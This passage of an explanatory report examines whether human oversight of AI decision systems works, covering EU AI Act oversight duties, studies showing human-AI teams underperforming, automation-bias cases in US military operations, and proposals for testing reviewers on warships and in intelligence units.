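Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover four of the five conditions fairly directly, but neither specifies how much time the overseer must have. Like the American directive, they also set no pass mark. Wilson and colleagues add that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear.

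The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the patrol ship's software. If a port authority used the same software to monitor civilian traffic, the exclusion would not apply, but Article 14 would cover that use only if it counted as high-risk.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its requirements to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A supplier has to confirm which date now applies to its kind of system.

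Some rules can encourage token oversight. Wilson and colleagues point out that certain rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation may therefore avoid the corresponding duties by adding a person who approves everything, without improving its decisions.

### Whether human review adds anything

Sceptics question the assumption behind all these rules, that human oversight helps. Wilson and colleagues quote a 2022 article by Ben Green, who found no empirical evidence that requiring people to oversee government algorithms improves matters. Green argued that such policies let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid blame for the harm it does.

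They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, but helped otherwise. The peak-load rows in the table above show how a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can lower performance by overturning some of its right answers. If this pattern holds for weapons, improving the software could make human review less useful, or even harmful. But an average over many decisions is weak evidence about rare errors with enormous consequences, which are the main reason for having a reviewer on a warship.

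A case from 2026 shows how much can depend on catching an error. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report from September that US forces, during the war with Iran, had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. They believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because of an intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. The intelligence report was "entirely false" about the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

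Keating considers it a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's report did not establish how the analyst had used AI, so nobody can tell whether the analyst trusted a machine too much or simply did careless work. The report also did not establish how the error came to light. The case could therefore support either side, because a later human check may have stopped the boarding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

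Of the five conditions, the commanders apparently had the authority, the means and, narrowly, the time to call off the boarding, but they lacked accurate information. Another approval step would have added little if the next officer had received the same conclusion without its sources. Keating describes a similar problem with the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people and was probably due to outdated data in a targeting system. Palantir, which makes the system, responded with changes intended to make it recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

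Defenders of human review reply that most of these reviewers never had a fair chance to catch the errors. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for clear procedures on how staff may use AI, human verification of lethal actions, reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. Hawley's team paired the Weapon Safe setting with better training. People have also caught such errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not report it to his superiors.

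The reply is reasonable, but it has less evidence than the sceptics' case. Petrov is one person, and officers who believed a false alarm and were quietly corrected rarely become famous. Mackiewicz offers only proposals, and Hawley's demonstration has no published scores. Acceptance tests run before and after a redesign would provide better evidence, and they could be used beyond ships. An intelligence unit could give its analysts 20 reports, each containing a false AI-written claim, and count how many of those claims they trace back to a source before the report reaches a commander.

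If the patrol ship's crews still catch only 7 errors in 20 after a redesign and more training, the navy should stop counting their review as a safeguard at that workload. It would then need another way to limit the harm, such as forbidding the ship to fire on any aircraft that only the software has identified.
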